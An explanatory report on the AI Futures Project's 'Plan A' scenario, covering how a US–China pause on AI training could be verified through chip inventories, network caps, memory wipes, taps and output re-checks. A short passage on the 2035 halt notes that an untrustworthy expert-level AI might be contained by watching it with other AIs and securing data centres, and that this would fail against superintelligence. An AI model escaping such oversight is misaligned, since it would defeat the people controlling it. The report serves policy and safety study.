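# Pausing AI training to set up a verified slowdown: the opening stage of Plan A

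## What is Plan A, and what is its opening pause for?

Plan A is a proposal for the United States and China to slow the development of artificial intelligence under a deal that lets each country verify the other's compliance. The AI Futures Project, a small American research nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it on July 9, 2026 as a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. The aim is to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive around 2030 without a deal.

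Plan A begins in 2029, when the two governments halt all new training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. They use the pause to count each other's chips, install monitoring equipment and negotiate the rules under which training can resume. This short pause prepares for a slowdown that lasts about ten years.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a detailed commentary for business readers, explains that the authors recommend carrying out the plan and predict the effects that would follow. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some passages but is not one of the authors, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good choices in the story, while every other country behaves as it naturally would, which includes trying to cheat. The authors therefore assume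 American consent, although they put the chance that Plan A happens at 3 to 15 percent, and they try to make Chinese consent believable.

Six people signed the scenario: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. Larsen started the project and had the final say on its content, though press coverage tends to lead with Kokotajlo. Dean led the research on verification, which the opening pause depends on most. The six chose to write a story because, they argue, most AI policy proposals turn out to be unworkable once someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed.

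Their case for slowing down starts from a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they can build more capable successors, which do the research faster still. Hamamoto reports that in the branch of the scenario where nobody slows down, AI fully automates coding in early 2030, and software research then runs at five times today's speed. Superintelligence follows about a year later, with research running 10,000 times as fast. The authors do not expect companies to keep control of their systems at that pace, and they think learning how to tell whether an AI is trustworthy will take years.

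### What stops and what continues

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. Anyone who copies the weights has copied the model. Training is the computation that sets the weights. A language model starts with random weights and predicts the next word across an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Inference is the use of the finished model. When someone asks a chatbot to check a contract, the chips use the weights to compute a reply, without changing the weights.

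Post-training, further training of a model that already works, blurs the line between training and inference. A company might have the model attempt thousands of programming problems, test each attempt, and then adjust the weights to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. Much of the computing in such a run is inference, since the model has to write all those attempts before the company can use them to adjust the weights.

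All of this takes compute, the processing power of AI chips. Compute is often measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the processing power of an Nvidia H100 chip. In the scenario, the first companies to declare their holdings are those that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million.

During the opening pause, new training runs stop but inference continues, so chatbots and coding agents keep working and AI companies keep earning money from the models they have already finished. Post-training changes weights, so under the definitions above it stops too, and a company could not release a retrained version of an existing model.

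Commentators differ on whether research stops as well as training. The post *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a temporary pause of "AI capabilities research", and Semafor describes a pause of frontier AI research, while Hamamoto mentions only new training runs. The narrower reading fits what the planned equipment could check, because a device in a data centre might detect a training run but cannot detect researchers' ideas.

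Some progress would therefore continue. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) concedes this about a pause in the US alone. Under the pause it describes, companies would have to spend all their compute on serving outside customers. Nobody could train a frontier model, but companies might generate data and store it for later training, and their engineers would keep making inference more efficient.

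### From the deal to the restart

In the story, AI dominates the 2028 American presidential campaign, and in 2029 the president proposes international cooperation to end the race. China accepts the deal. Its leaders have been worrying about job losses, social disruption and rogue AI, and about what the United States might do to them if it reached superintelligence first.

The checks that follow are deliberately crude. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers, including chip factories, publish their big purchases and sales. Analysts from many countries review these records, and each government sends inspectors to the other's sites. By the end of 2029, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI compute.

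New training runs have meanwhile stopped. The two sides fit each other's data centres with devices that verify that no new training is happening. Other countries join, and by the end of the year most of the world belongs to what the scenario calls the Consortium. In 2030 its members settle on four principles, and research and development restart:

- **Buy time.** Governments slow AI progress whenever they need to in order to have high confidence in safety.
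- **Total research transparency.** Companies open almost all their AI research to public view, while model weights and customers' use of the models stay private.
- **Diffuse AI broadly.** With algorithms public and progress slow, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.
- **Reversibility.** Progress comes from bigger data centres more than from better algorithms, because an owner can switch off a data centre and nobody can recall a leaked algorithm.

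Plan A stops all training, even though it intends to restart within a year or so, mainly because a total ban is easier to check than a set of rules. During the pause, any large training run breaks the deal, so inspectors do not have to judge whether it was safe. Once training resumes, they must tell permitted runs from forbidden ones, which requires better equipment, access to the research and an agreed text. The August proposals similarly describe a pause as relatively simple to enforce, and as a stopgap until measures that allow training to resume are in place. A one-page summary added in September makes the link between the pause and verification explicit: find the world's AI compute, pause training while engineers develop better verification, then resume under safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough) and research transparency.

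There is a diplomatic reason too. If training continued during the talks, the side in front could gain from dragging them out.

A critic argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the scenario contains only half a deal, because it describes in detail how to make compute visible to governments but gives no procedures for making decisions. If that is right, working monitors would not be enough to end the pause. The talks would also have to settle how the Consortium decides which training runs to allow, and two rival governments may find that harder than installing hardware.

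### How long the pause lasts

The scenario's dates only roughly indicate how long the pause lasts. Training stops at some point in 2029, after China accepts, and restarts at some point in 2030. Neither Hamamoto's account nor the *Short summary* gives a figure in months, though the latter mentions "a long period of negotiations" before training resumes. A pause of six to twelve months would fit the dates, but so would one of a year and a half, so "six to twelve months" is best treated as an inference from them.

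Alexander writes that the technology to monitor data centres would take one to two years to have ready. This is an estimate of engineering time, not of the length of the pause. The pause could be shorter if the work began before the deal. If the work began on the day of the deal, a pause meant to last under a year would have to end with cruder equipment or last longer than planned.

### The other pause, in 2035

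Plan A contains a second halt, which readers often confuse with the opening pause. Alexander's introduction makes them easy to confuse because it moves straight from tracking chips to the renewed push to train in the early 2030s, and uses the word "pause" for something that happens years later.

In 2035 AI systems equal or surpass top human experts in every field, and the Consortium stops making them more capable. This halt is meant to avoid losing control of the AI, not to install verification, which has been running for years. People can still hope to control an untrustworthy expert-level system by securing the data centre and having AIs from other companies and countries watch it, but those methods would fail against a superintelligence. During the halt, the Consortium puts the AIs to work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI's goals and behaviour to match what people want. Scaling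 resumes in 2040 in the scenario, although Alexander writes of spending roughly ten years on this stage.

The opening pause comes before AI has automated AI research and lasts until governments can supervise training, whereas the 2035 pause lasts until they can trust the resulting AI systems.

### The alternatives: Plans B, C, D and S

According to the AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, the letters began as shorthand inside the organisation. The scenario uses them for the main ways the United States could respond in 2029.

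- **Plan B:** the United States sabotages China's AI programme to widen its own lead, and spends that lead on safety.
- **Plan C:** the leading company uses up part of its lead by slowing down for a month or more to work on safety, with no international deal.
- **Plan D:** companies race at nearly full speed and give safety a small share of their resources, at least 1 percent.
- **Plan S:** governments stop frontier development for at least a few years, and perhaps indefinitely.

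The authors think Plan D is the most likely. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) describes it as the path the world is mostly still on.

Plan S is the plan most similar to the opening pause. In both, inspectors track the chips, existing models keep running and nobody trains new ones. Plan S also bans research into better algorithms and sets no early date for a restart. The difference in timing is smaller in what the authors think are the best versions of Plan S, which would let development resume after several years of planning. If the opening pause kept running past its planned end, it would become Plan S even if nobody had chosen that.

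The AI Futures Project told one reader that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". It prefers Plan A because it expects a shutdown deal to collapse within a decade or so, and safety researchers would have had only older models to study in the meantime. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the plan's co-authors cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years. A reader who thinks treaties last longer than that, or who doubts that experimenting on stronger models improves safety, has good reason to prefer Plan S.

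### Three claims to keep apart

Discussion of Plan A tends to conflate three questions about the opening pause: whether governments could carry it out, whether it is a good idea, and whether it is needed. Someone could think the pause is feasible but a bad idea, or a good idea but unnecessary.

Calling a pause *feasible* means that governments could legally order it and would have the technical means to find nearly all the chips and confirm that data centres are running models without training them. The scenario cannot show that governments would choose to pause, because it assumes American cooperation from the start.

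A pause is *desirable* if the danger it removes outweighs the harm it does. The estimates here bear on this only indirectly, because they cover whole slowdowns and don't isolate what the first year's halt contributes. Lifland's median estimate, as Hamamoto reports it, gives Plan A a 42 percent chance of leading to a great future, against 10 percent for Plan D, though Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise values. *Five counterintuitive insights* gives one co-author's estimates as 95 percent for ten years of Plan A executed well, 50 percent for a crude slowdown enforced by caps on compute, and 20 percent for no slowdown. Much of the gap between 42 and 95 percent is presumably because the higher figure assumes good execution, while Lifland's covers good and bad implementations alike. The same co-author warns that a slowdown that comes too early, or that governments run badly, can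 leave the world worse off than before, though even a naive one is probably better than nothing.

A stronger claim is that a pause should be a precondition, meaning that a longer slowdown should not begin without one. The AI Futures Project does not go that far. Its August proposals list a pause as the first and simplest of four options for regulating American companies, and say that skipping the pause might be best if catastrophic capabilities seem far enough away. A government could instead start by requiring companies to devote, say, 70 percent of their compute to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research that they publish. Or it could bar them from using any model less than about nine months old to do AI research. The project wrote these options for a government that can send auditors into its own companies. The United States and China would find it much harder to audit each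 other, but the project still calls the options promising for an international deal.

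## Could most of the world's AI chips be found and declared in time?

Inspectors can enforce a training ban only on chips they know about. They can install monitoring devices in a data centre once they have its address, but a government that hid some chips could keep training in secret while every declared site passed its checks. The pause therefore first needs an inventory of the world's AI chips, with their owners and locations, that both governments believe.

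Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement of an AI agreement into monitoring declared chips, tracking new ones as they leave the factory, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. If it fails, inspectors would monitor "only the compute that actors choose to show".

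### Following the chips from factory to data centre

Inspectors would start at the factories, because very few companies can make AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all the advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Inspectors could therefore check the processor count against memory sales. Outsiders already make rough counts. The research group Epoch AI, for example, estimates output from earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). It is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon's in-house chips. Under a deal, inspectors could use the factories' own records instead of such estimates.

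Production records show how many chips were made but not where they are, so the next step is to follow the sales. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. It proposes collecting several years of sales records from chip designers, distributors and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Foreign inspectors could check samples of them. Sales records get less reliable further from the factory. For its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reviewed Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026. It found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted American-designed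 chips, and buyers often hid such purchases inside large orders for many products from many vendors. Fifty-six chips are far too few to matter, but an investigator looking for 50,000 would run into the same kind of paperwork.

Owners then declare the chips they hold. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so five honest declarations would quickly account for most of it. All five companies are American, so their declarations would reassure the Chinese government more than the American one.

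Satellite images and electricity records can be used to check for data centres without relying on anyone's honesty. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and could fit into some 2,000 square metres, but it needs the cooling towers or large chillers of a far bigger building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program that sorted satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents the cooling equipment resembles a supermarket's, and 100 fit in a shipping container. Smaller sites are also harder to identify from their electricity use. Data centres draw power evenly day and night, but so do smelters and cryptocurrency mines, so an unusual meter reading can justify an inspection but can't confirm that the site is a data centre.

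Finally, inspectors count the chips at each site. Public researchers have started listing the sites. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's July 2026 catalogue had more than 60 very large sites, finished or under construction, with a capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute. Scott Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that most chips sit in giant data centres that are hard to hide. The catalogue doesn't yet confirm this, but he may be right, since it covers only the largest sites that researchers can verify from public sources.

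### How a mismatch exposes missing chips

Each of these methods counts the same chips at a different stage, so a gap between two counts suggests where chips went missing. If a distributor received more chips than it invoiced, investigators go to the distributor. If a site declares 10,000 H100-equivalents but draws 20 megawatts, more power than those chips should need, they look for undeclared machines in the building.

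Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that owned them. (The paper describes these figures as numbers of chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's figure in H100-equivalents.) Of the remaining 4.5 million or so, 1.12 million went to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. They think further work would trace most of the 4.5 million and leave around a million unaccounted for.

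Public information might account for about 95 percent of the 20.2 million chips. Governments would have to account for the remaining million using private company records and inspections.

Many gaps in the count would arise without anyone cheating, because newly sold chips take time to install. Epoch AI assumes that a chip takes about three months to get from sale to operation, and so estimates that only about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then. A count of working data centres at that point would have missed about a fifth of the total. Inspectors would also need to check warehouses and shipments, or freeze deliveries while they count.

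### What Plan A's estimates measure

Three figures for Plan A circulate, and they are easy to mistake for competing answers to one question.

Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The 1.5 percent they miss would include chips that owners lost, scrapped or never thought to report, as well as any that a government hid.

The 99 percent figure follows from the 1 percent of AI compute that each side in the scenario might still be hiding at the end of 2029. It concerns deliberate concealment and describes what the scenario's fictional governments believe.

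In the project's research on covert projects, the median estimate is that a competent Chinese effort could divert 0.5 percent of the world's compute. One of the plan's co-authors thinks the American figure would be similar, though the team has studied it less closely. Inspectors could fail to find 1.5 percent of chips when only a third of those belonged to a secret programme, so the three numbers are compatible.

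Alexander infers from the figure of 98.5 percent of existing chips that the United States could audit at least 98.5 percent of *China's* chips, but this doesn't follow, because the untraced chips may be disproportionately in China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China and 72 percent to the United States, so 0.5 percent of world compute is about 5 percent of China's. If the untraced 1.5 percent were all in China, American inspectors would be missing about 15 percent of the Chinese stock. The true share is probably well below that, but chips in China do seem harder to trace than average, since they make up a quarter of those that Epoch AI could not match to an owner.

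American analysts could not detect a 5 percent diversion of chips from outside China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that two groups independently estimated China's compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but they were confident in that number only to within a factor of ten. To do better, the United States needs access to Chinese companies' records and facilities.

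### How much could a hidden stock train?

To convert these percentages into numbers of chips, we need an estimate of the world's current stock. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 grew at the same rate during 2026, the total would now be around 50 million. Quarterly sales give a similar total. The main designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, and Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that quarterly sales grow about 2.5-fold a year.

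Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as the largest training run of known size, at about 5×10²⁶ operations. It also finds that frontier training runs have grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continued after Grok 4, a frontier run in late 2026 would be about ten times as large. The table shows how long a hidden stock of chips would take to complete each run.

| World stock (H100-equivalents) | Share hidden | Chips hidden (H100-equivalents) | Days to match Grok 4 | Days for a run ten times larger |
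|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million (end of 2025) | 0.5% | 100,000 | 58 | 579 |
| 20 million (end of 2025) | 1.5% | 300,000 | 19 | 193 |
| 50 million (end of 2026) | 0.5% | 250,000 | 23 | 231 |
| 50 million (end of 2026) | 1.5% | 750,000 | 8 | 77 |

These times are calculated by assuming that each H100-equivalent performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a figure that Scher and colleagues also use and call realistic but optimistic. The calculation also assumes that all the chips work on one run as efficiently as if they shared a building, which hidden chips probably could not do. Even if training took three times as long, a cheat with 0.5 percent of today's stock could repeat Grok 4's training run well within a six-month pause.

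That would be a serious violation, but it would not put the cheat ahead. AI companies need compute for research as well as for final training runs, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, about seven times the 250,000 in the table. A single secret site with 250,000 would be larger than any data centre in Epoch AI's records as of February 2025, when the largest had 200,000. To keep each site too small for satellites to detect reliably, a cheat would have to split the 250,000 across at least 25 sites, which would together draw at least 250 megawatts.

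### A stricter design: MIRI's draft agreement

Plan A starts with owners of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, but MIRI's draft sets the threshold for declaration at 16, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because few individuals own that many, and because a cluster of that size would take about two years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the size at which their ban begins.

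Countries would have 120 days to register every larger cluster and move it into a monitored site. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and governments would update it every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them, but would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction. Large data centres could stay where they are. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

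The draft also includes a schedule that starts with the largest clusters:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | When authorities register it | Time to train with 10²⁴ operations | Usefulness of satellites to the other country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | under 3 hours | high |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | high |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | limited |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | none |
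| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | none |

The schedule allows two years for the smallest clusters, which contradicts the treaty text's limit of 120 days for all of them. The two-year figure looks more realistic, because Scher and colleagues themselves expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find, and say that moving chips may first require building new data centre space.

They expect finding the large sites to be much quicker, taking days or weeks. They also expect the first few days to cover most of the world's chips, because a few sites hold most of them. They base this on a statistical curve fitted to data on AI supercomputers. The Day 1 deadline also assumes that governments have spent months preparing and have already located every cluster above 1,000. The think tank IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's help.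 The agencies could do this before any deal.

Most chips could probably be registered within a few months if both governments prepared and cooperated. Some would still be missed, and one member of MIRI's team guesses that the number would be between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is at most 1 percent of today's stock.

### What could go wrong in the first year

**Smuggled chips** are the most obvious source of a hidden stock, because they have already dropped out of official sales records. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024 (*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S*, 2025). Scher and colleagues put the total so far at between 100,000 and a million H100s. The top of that range is 2 percent of today's stock, which is more than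 the 1.5 percent that inspectors are expected to miss in total under Plan A.

Many smuggled chips presumably run in ordinary commercial data centres, where the Chinese authorities could find them if they wanted to. Their owners may be afraid to come forward, and Scher and colleagues suggest paying people to hand over their chips or move them to a monitored site. The harder problem is that the US government doesn't know how many smuggled chips to expect. If the Chinese government declared 300,000, American analysts would struggle to tell whether another 300,000 were missing.

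**Chinese production** causes a similar difficulty on a smaller scale. Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 3 percent of the total in Voronoi's ranking. If Huawei under-reported its output by 25 percent, it could hide about 33,000 each quarter. American inspectors would need to start work in the Chinese factories early in the pause and also examine several years of past production.

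**Training spread over many sites** would let an evader avoid building anything large. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* conceded that the draft agreement left this loophole open. An evader could collect thousands of chips in groups just below the limit of 16, train one model across all of them over the internet, and deny everything if inspectors found one group. The paper simulated such networks and proposed a second limit, on memory. Any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would also have to register. According to the simulations, this would nearly double the evader's costs and require five times as many sites. The network would then need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, any of whom could report it.

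This reassurance depends on the limit being very low. If a deal let clusters of up to 10,000 H100-equivalents go undeclared, an evader could reach 250,000 with 25 sites and far fewer people. Plan A's verifiers could start with the large owners, but they would have to cover much smaller clusters too before the two sides could reasonably trust the inventory.

**Older and consumer chips** matter less in the first year. Sales records for AI chips are weakest before 2023, but chips from that period are a small part of today's stock because it has grown so fast since. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming chips, which are numerous, out of their analysis. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that hundreds of small chips are a poor substitute for one H100, because communication delays and limited memory make each far less useful than its raw speed suggests.

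### What could go wrong over a decade

Some of these problems grow with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach the same level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 1,100 in two years, too few for satellites to detect reliably. Older and consumer chips would also become more useful to a cheater for the same reason. Plan A and MIRI's draft both include measures to slow algorithmic progress, partly to keep the inventory meaningful.

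Secret chipmaking in China is also a long-term concern. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can build a covert factory for frontier AI chips today, because such factories are too large and complex. OODA Loop's *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West*, which relays a Reuters investigation, describes a Chinese prototype of the kind of machine used to make the most advanced chips. Engineers finished it in early 2025 and were still testing it. The prototype, which fills most of a factory floor, won't supply a secret programme during a one-year pause, but it could in the 2030s.

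Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a country hiding 1.5 percent of its compute would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. One reader objected that the pause begins only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive, and that Plan A publishes most of the research a covert team would need. An author replied that compute drives progress and the covert team would have very little, about 500,000 H100-equivalents compared with around 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. About half of the world's total would be doing AI research, so the covert team would have about 1/200 as much compute as the open effort it was trying to match. This explains why the team would be slow, but it doesn't establish that the delay would be ten years rather than five. That depends on how far published algorithms can make up for missing chips.

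One Plan A author estimates the risk of a covert project overtaking the deal in the first ten years at about 20 percent. That includes cases where the project is only on course to overtake but forces the other countries to respond. The estimate is a personal judgement about the whole decade, not the chance that the opening inventory fails.

Once inspectors track every new chip from the factory, a country can add few chips to those it hid from the inventory during the opening pause. That hidden stock is therefore close to the most its covert project will ever have.

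## Can a data centre be limited to running models without training them?

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check what the owners do with them. The easiest rule to enforce would be that the chips stay switched off, since a large data centre draws a huge amount of power when it runs. But *notes on software based compute usage verification* observes that people may be attached to their AI assistants, which also have economic value. The opening pause therefore lets existing models keep running. The same chips can also train models, so inspectors need a way to tell the two uses apart.

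### Why training needs far more communication

To train a large model quickly, a company loads a copy onto each of many groups of chips and gives each group different data. At each step, every group calculates a proposed adjustment to each weight, and the groups combine these adjustments before the next step. If the model has a trillion weights and each adjustment takes two bytes, each group has about 2 terabytes to send.

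Clymer (2026), in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, puts the capacity of the fast cables between server racks at about 400 gigabytes per second, enough to exchange 2 terabytes of data in five seconds. If inspectors replaced those cables with a link that carries 100 megabytes per second, the same exchange would take 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours. Training a strong model takes at least thousands of exchanges this size. A thousand would take 231 days, and ten thousand more than six years.

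Inference needs much less bandwidth. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token takes two to four bytes. A group of chips that writes a million tokens per second sends only 2 to 4 megabytes per second, which the slower link could easily carry. The groups also don't need to exchange data with each other, because each one serves its own users.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, would require roughly 100 gigabytes per second in and out of each group of chips, while a group of 72 chips running the model needs around one megabyte per second.

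### Why the cap sits between groups of chips

A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes of memory, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes, so at least 25 chips must share the model. They pass intermediate results to each other for every token. Capping the bandwidth between these chips would severely slow the chatbot as well as any training, so inspectors would have to cap only the links that connect the group to the rest of the data centre and beyond. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, suggests groups of a few hundred chips in a draft design for verification equipment, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*.

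Capping the links between groups of chips can stop frontier training but not small training runs, because the chips inside a group can still train a model together. At the speed per chip assumed earlier for hidden stocks, a group of 300 would need about 53 years to repeat Grok 4's training run, but only 39 days to reach the size at which MIRI's draft treaty bans training. Clymer warns that companies might keep improving their algorithms by training thousands of small models, one per rack, since only the results would need to cross the capped links.

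### Capping the network

Engineers install a cap by unplugging the high-speed cables between groups and putting a limiting device on the slower links that remain. The device reveals only how much data crosses each link, so the operator can encrypt the data.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small version on two rented servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each, and set the limit at one megabyte per second. Their training runs sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation peaked at around 700 kilobytes per second. Short videos needed less bandwidth than images because the chips spent longer computing each video.

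Loading a model onto the chips is a normal part of inference, but it broke the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that operators could first load the weights onto a server that the inspectors trust, which would check that the model is approved before passing it on.

Clymer proposes a tighter cap of 100 kilobytes per second for each rack of about 100 chips, based on Google's traffic. Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month with roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, or about 6,000 tokens (20 kilobytes) per second for each rack. But some racks are much busier than the average. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 chips serving text at full speed need 1.4 megabytes per second, 14 times Clymer's cap. Images would be even harder to fit under the cap, because the 700-kilobyte peaks came from a cluster of only four chips making one image every two seconds.

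A cap also becomes less effective if developers find ways to train with less communication. One published method, DiLoCo, lets each copy of the model train separately for hundreds of steps before the copies exchange updates. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested it with an exchange every 500 steps, total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. But the exchanges still came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which set off the alarm.

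The table shows how much a cap would slow training of a trillion-weight model, assuming each step takes ten seconds of computing and nobody compresses the updates.

| Cap on each group's link | Time for one exchange | Slowdown if groups exchange every step | Slowdown if groups exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MB per second | 5.6 hours | 2,000-fold | 5-fold |
| 1 MB per second | 23 days | 200,000-fold | 400-fold |
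| 100 KB per second | 231 days | 2,000,000-fold | 4,000-fold |

Replacing the fast cables with ordinary ones would therefore stop conventional training but might only hinder the newer kind. A limit of one megabyte per second would hinder it much more, though perhaps not permanently. Clymer thinks developers could plausibly compress updates about 100-fold with more research, which would cut the 400-fold slowdown to about 5-fold. Nobody knows how well such methods would work for a frontier model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say they don't know whether a dangerous training run could succeed with much less traffic than they measured.

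Even so, caps are the method closest to being ready. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could deploy a software version in a couple of person-weeks. They call their version "trivially spoofable" because it runs on the operator's machines and relies on the operator's reports. Rival governments would therefore need separate devices, and inspectors to confirm the installation. Clymer thinks engineers could do this securely with a year's notice.

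### Checking what is in the chips' memory

Training leaves data in memory that inference doesn't need, such as updated weights and unfinished adjustments. Inspectors can rule out the presence of this data without reading the memory, by showing that the memory has no room for it.

Inspectors carry out a memory wipe by having the operator fill the data centre's memory with random numbers. The inspectors' computer supplies a short starting value, and the data centre's machines use it to generate numbers until their memory is full. The inspectors' computer then requests the numbers at randomly chosen locations, allowing too little time for the machines to recalculate them or fetch them from elsewhere. If the machines return the right numbers, the numbers must be in memory and the previous contents must be gone. The operator then reloads an approved model. The procedure reveals almost nothing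 about the operator's business, since the inspectors see only numbers they could have calculated themselves.

The engineering firm Amodo Design tried this on a server with Nvidia H200 chips (Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*). Extrapolating from the results, it estimated that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes without the disks and about 24 hours with them, because the test disk slowed to an average of about 160 megabytes per second. Keeping disks out of the monitored groups might avoid this delay. Amodo Design expects that less than a gigabyte would remain unwiped, but it still has to work out how to shrink the software that must stay in memory during the wipe.

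If the disks were elsewhere, a daily wipe would take up about 3 percent of each tray's working time. It would also make a network cap more effective, because at one megabyte per second only 86 gigabytes of new data could enter a group between wipes, while a full set of a trillion weights is 2,000 gigabytes. Clymer, however, rates wipes as "maybe impractical" because they would have to erase more than 99.99 percent of a rack's memory, including parts that outsiders may not know about.

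A related method, proof of memory, would not interrupt the service. Inspectors compare the memory the declared inference needs with the memory the machines have, and check that little is left over for anything else. Clymer thinks this is probably practical but knew of no robust demonstration.

### Recording traffic with network taps

A network tap makes a record of the data crossing a link, while a cap only limits the amount. The installer splits the fibre-optic cable so that a copy of the signal reaches a small device, which calculates a hash of each batch of data, a short fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct the data. Anyone who later receives the data can recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody has altered the record.

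*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a scheme in which the inspecting country receives only timestamped hashes of the cluster's traffic. The operator must later show that the workloads it declared account for that traffic. In Cankaya's version, the operator also recalculates every hash to check that the tap isn't sending the inspecting country anything else.

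Companies already use ordinary taps widely. Cankaya notes that the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 tapping and recording devices in Frankfurt. A tap for a US–China deal would have to withstand attack by either government, and no such tap exists yet. Cankaya's earlier research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, lists unanswered questions about whether splitting the signal leaves enough light in the fastest cables and whether factories could make secure taps in time.

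Taps and caps both rely on data not leaving by another route, such as radio signals or the power lines. Cankaya thinks that blocking every such leak is unrealistic, but that shielding and jamming could keep total leakage below a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, sending 2 terabytes would take about 500 years.

### Re-computing a sample of outputs

Taps show that a reply left the data centre but not which model produced it. Inspectors can check this by running the declared model on the same input and comparing the replies. If the operator had used a different model or changed the weights, the replies would not match.

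Inspectors don't need to repeat much of the work. Suppose a fraction *p* of the outputs did not come from the declared model, and inspectors check *n* outputs at random. The chance that they miss all the false outputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that they find at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula, which Cankaya uses, to a data centre that produces a billion outputs a day.

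| Outputs checked | Share of the day's outputs | Chance of detection if 1% are false | If 0.1% are false | If 0.01% are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.00003% | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.0003% | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.003% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

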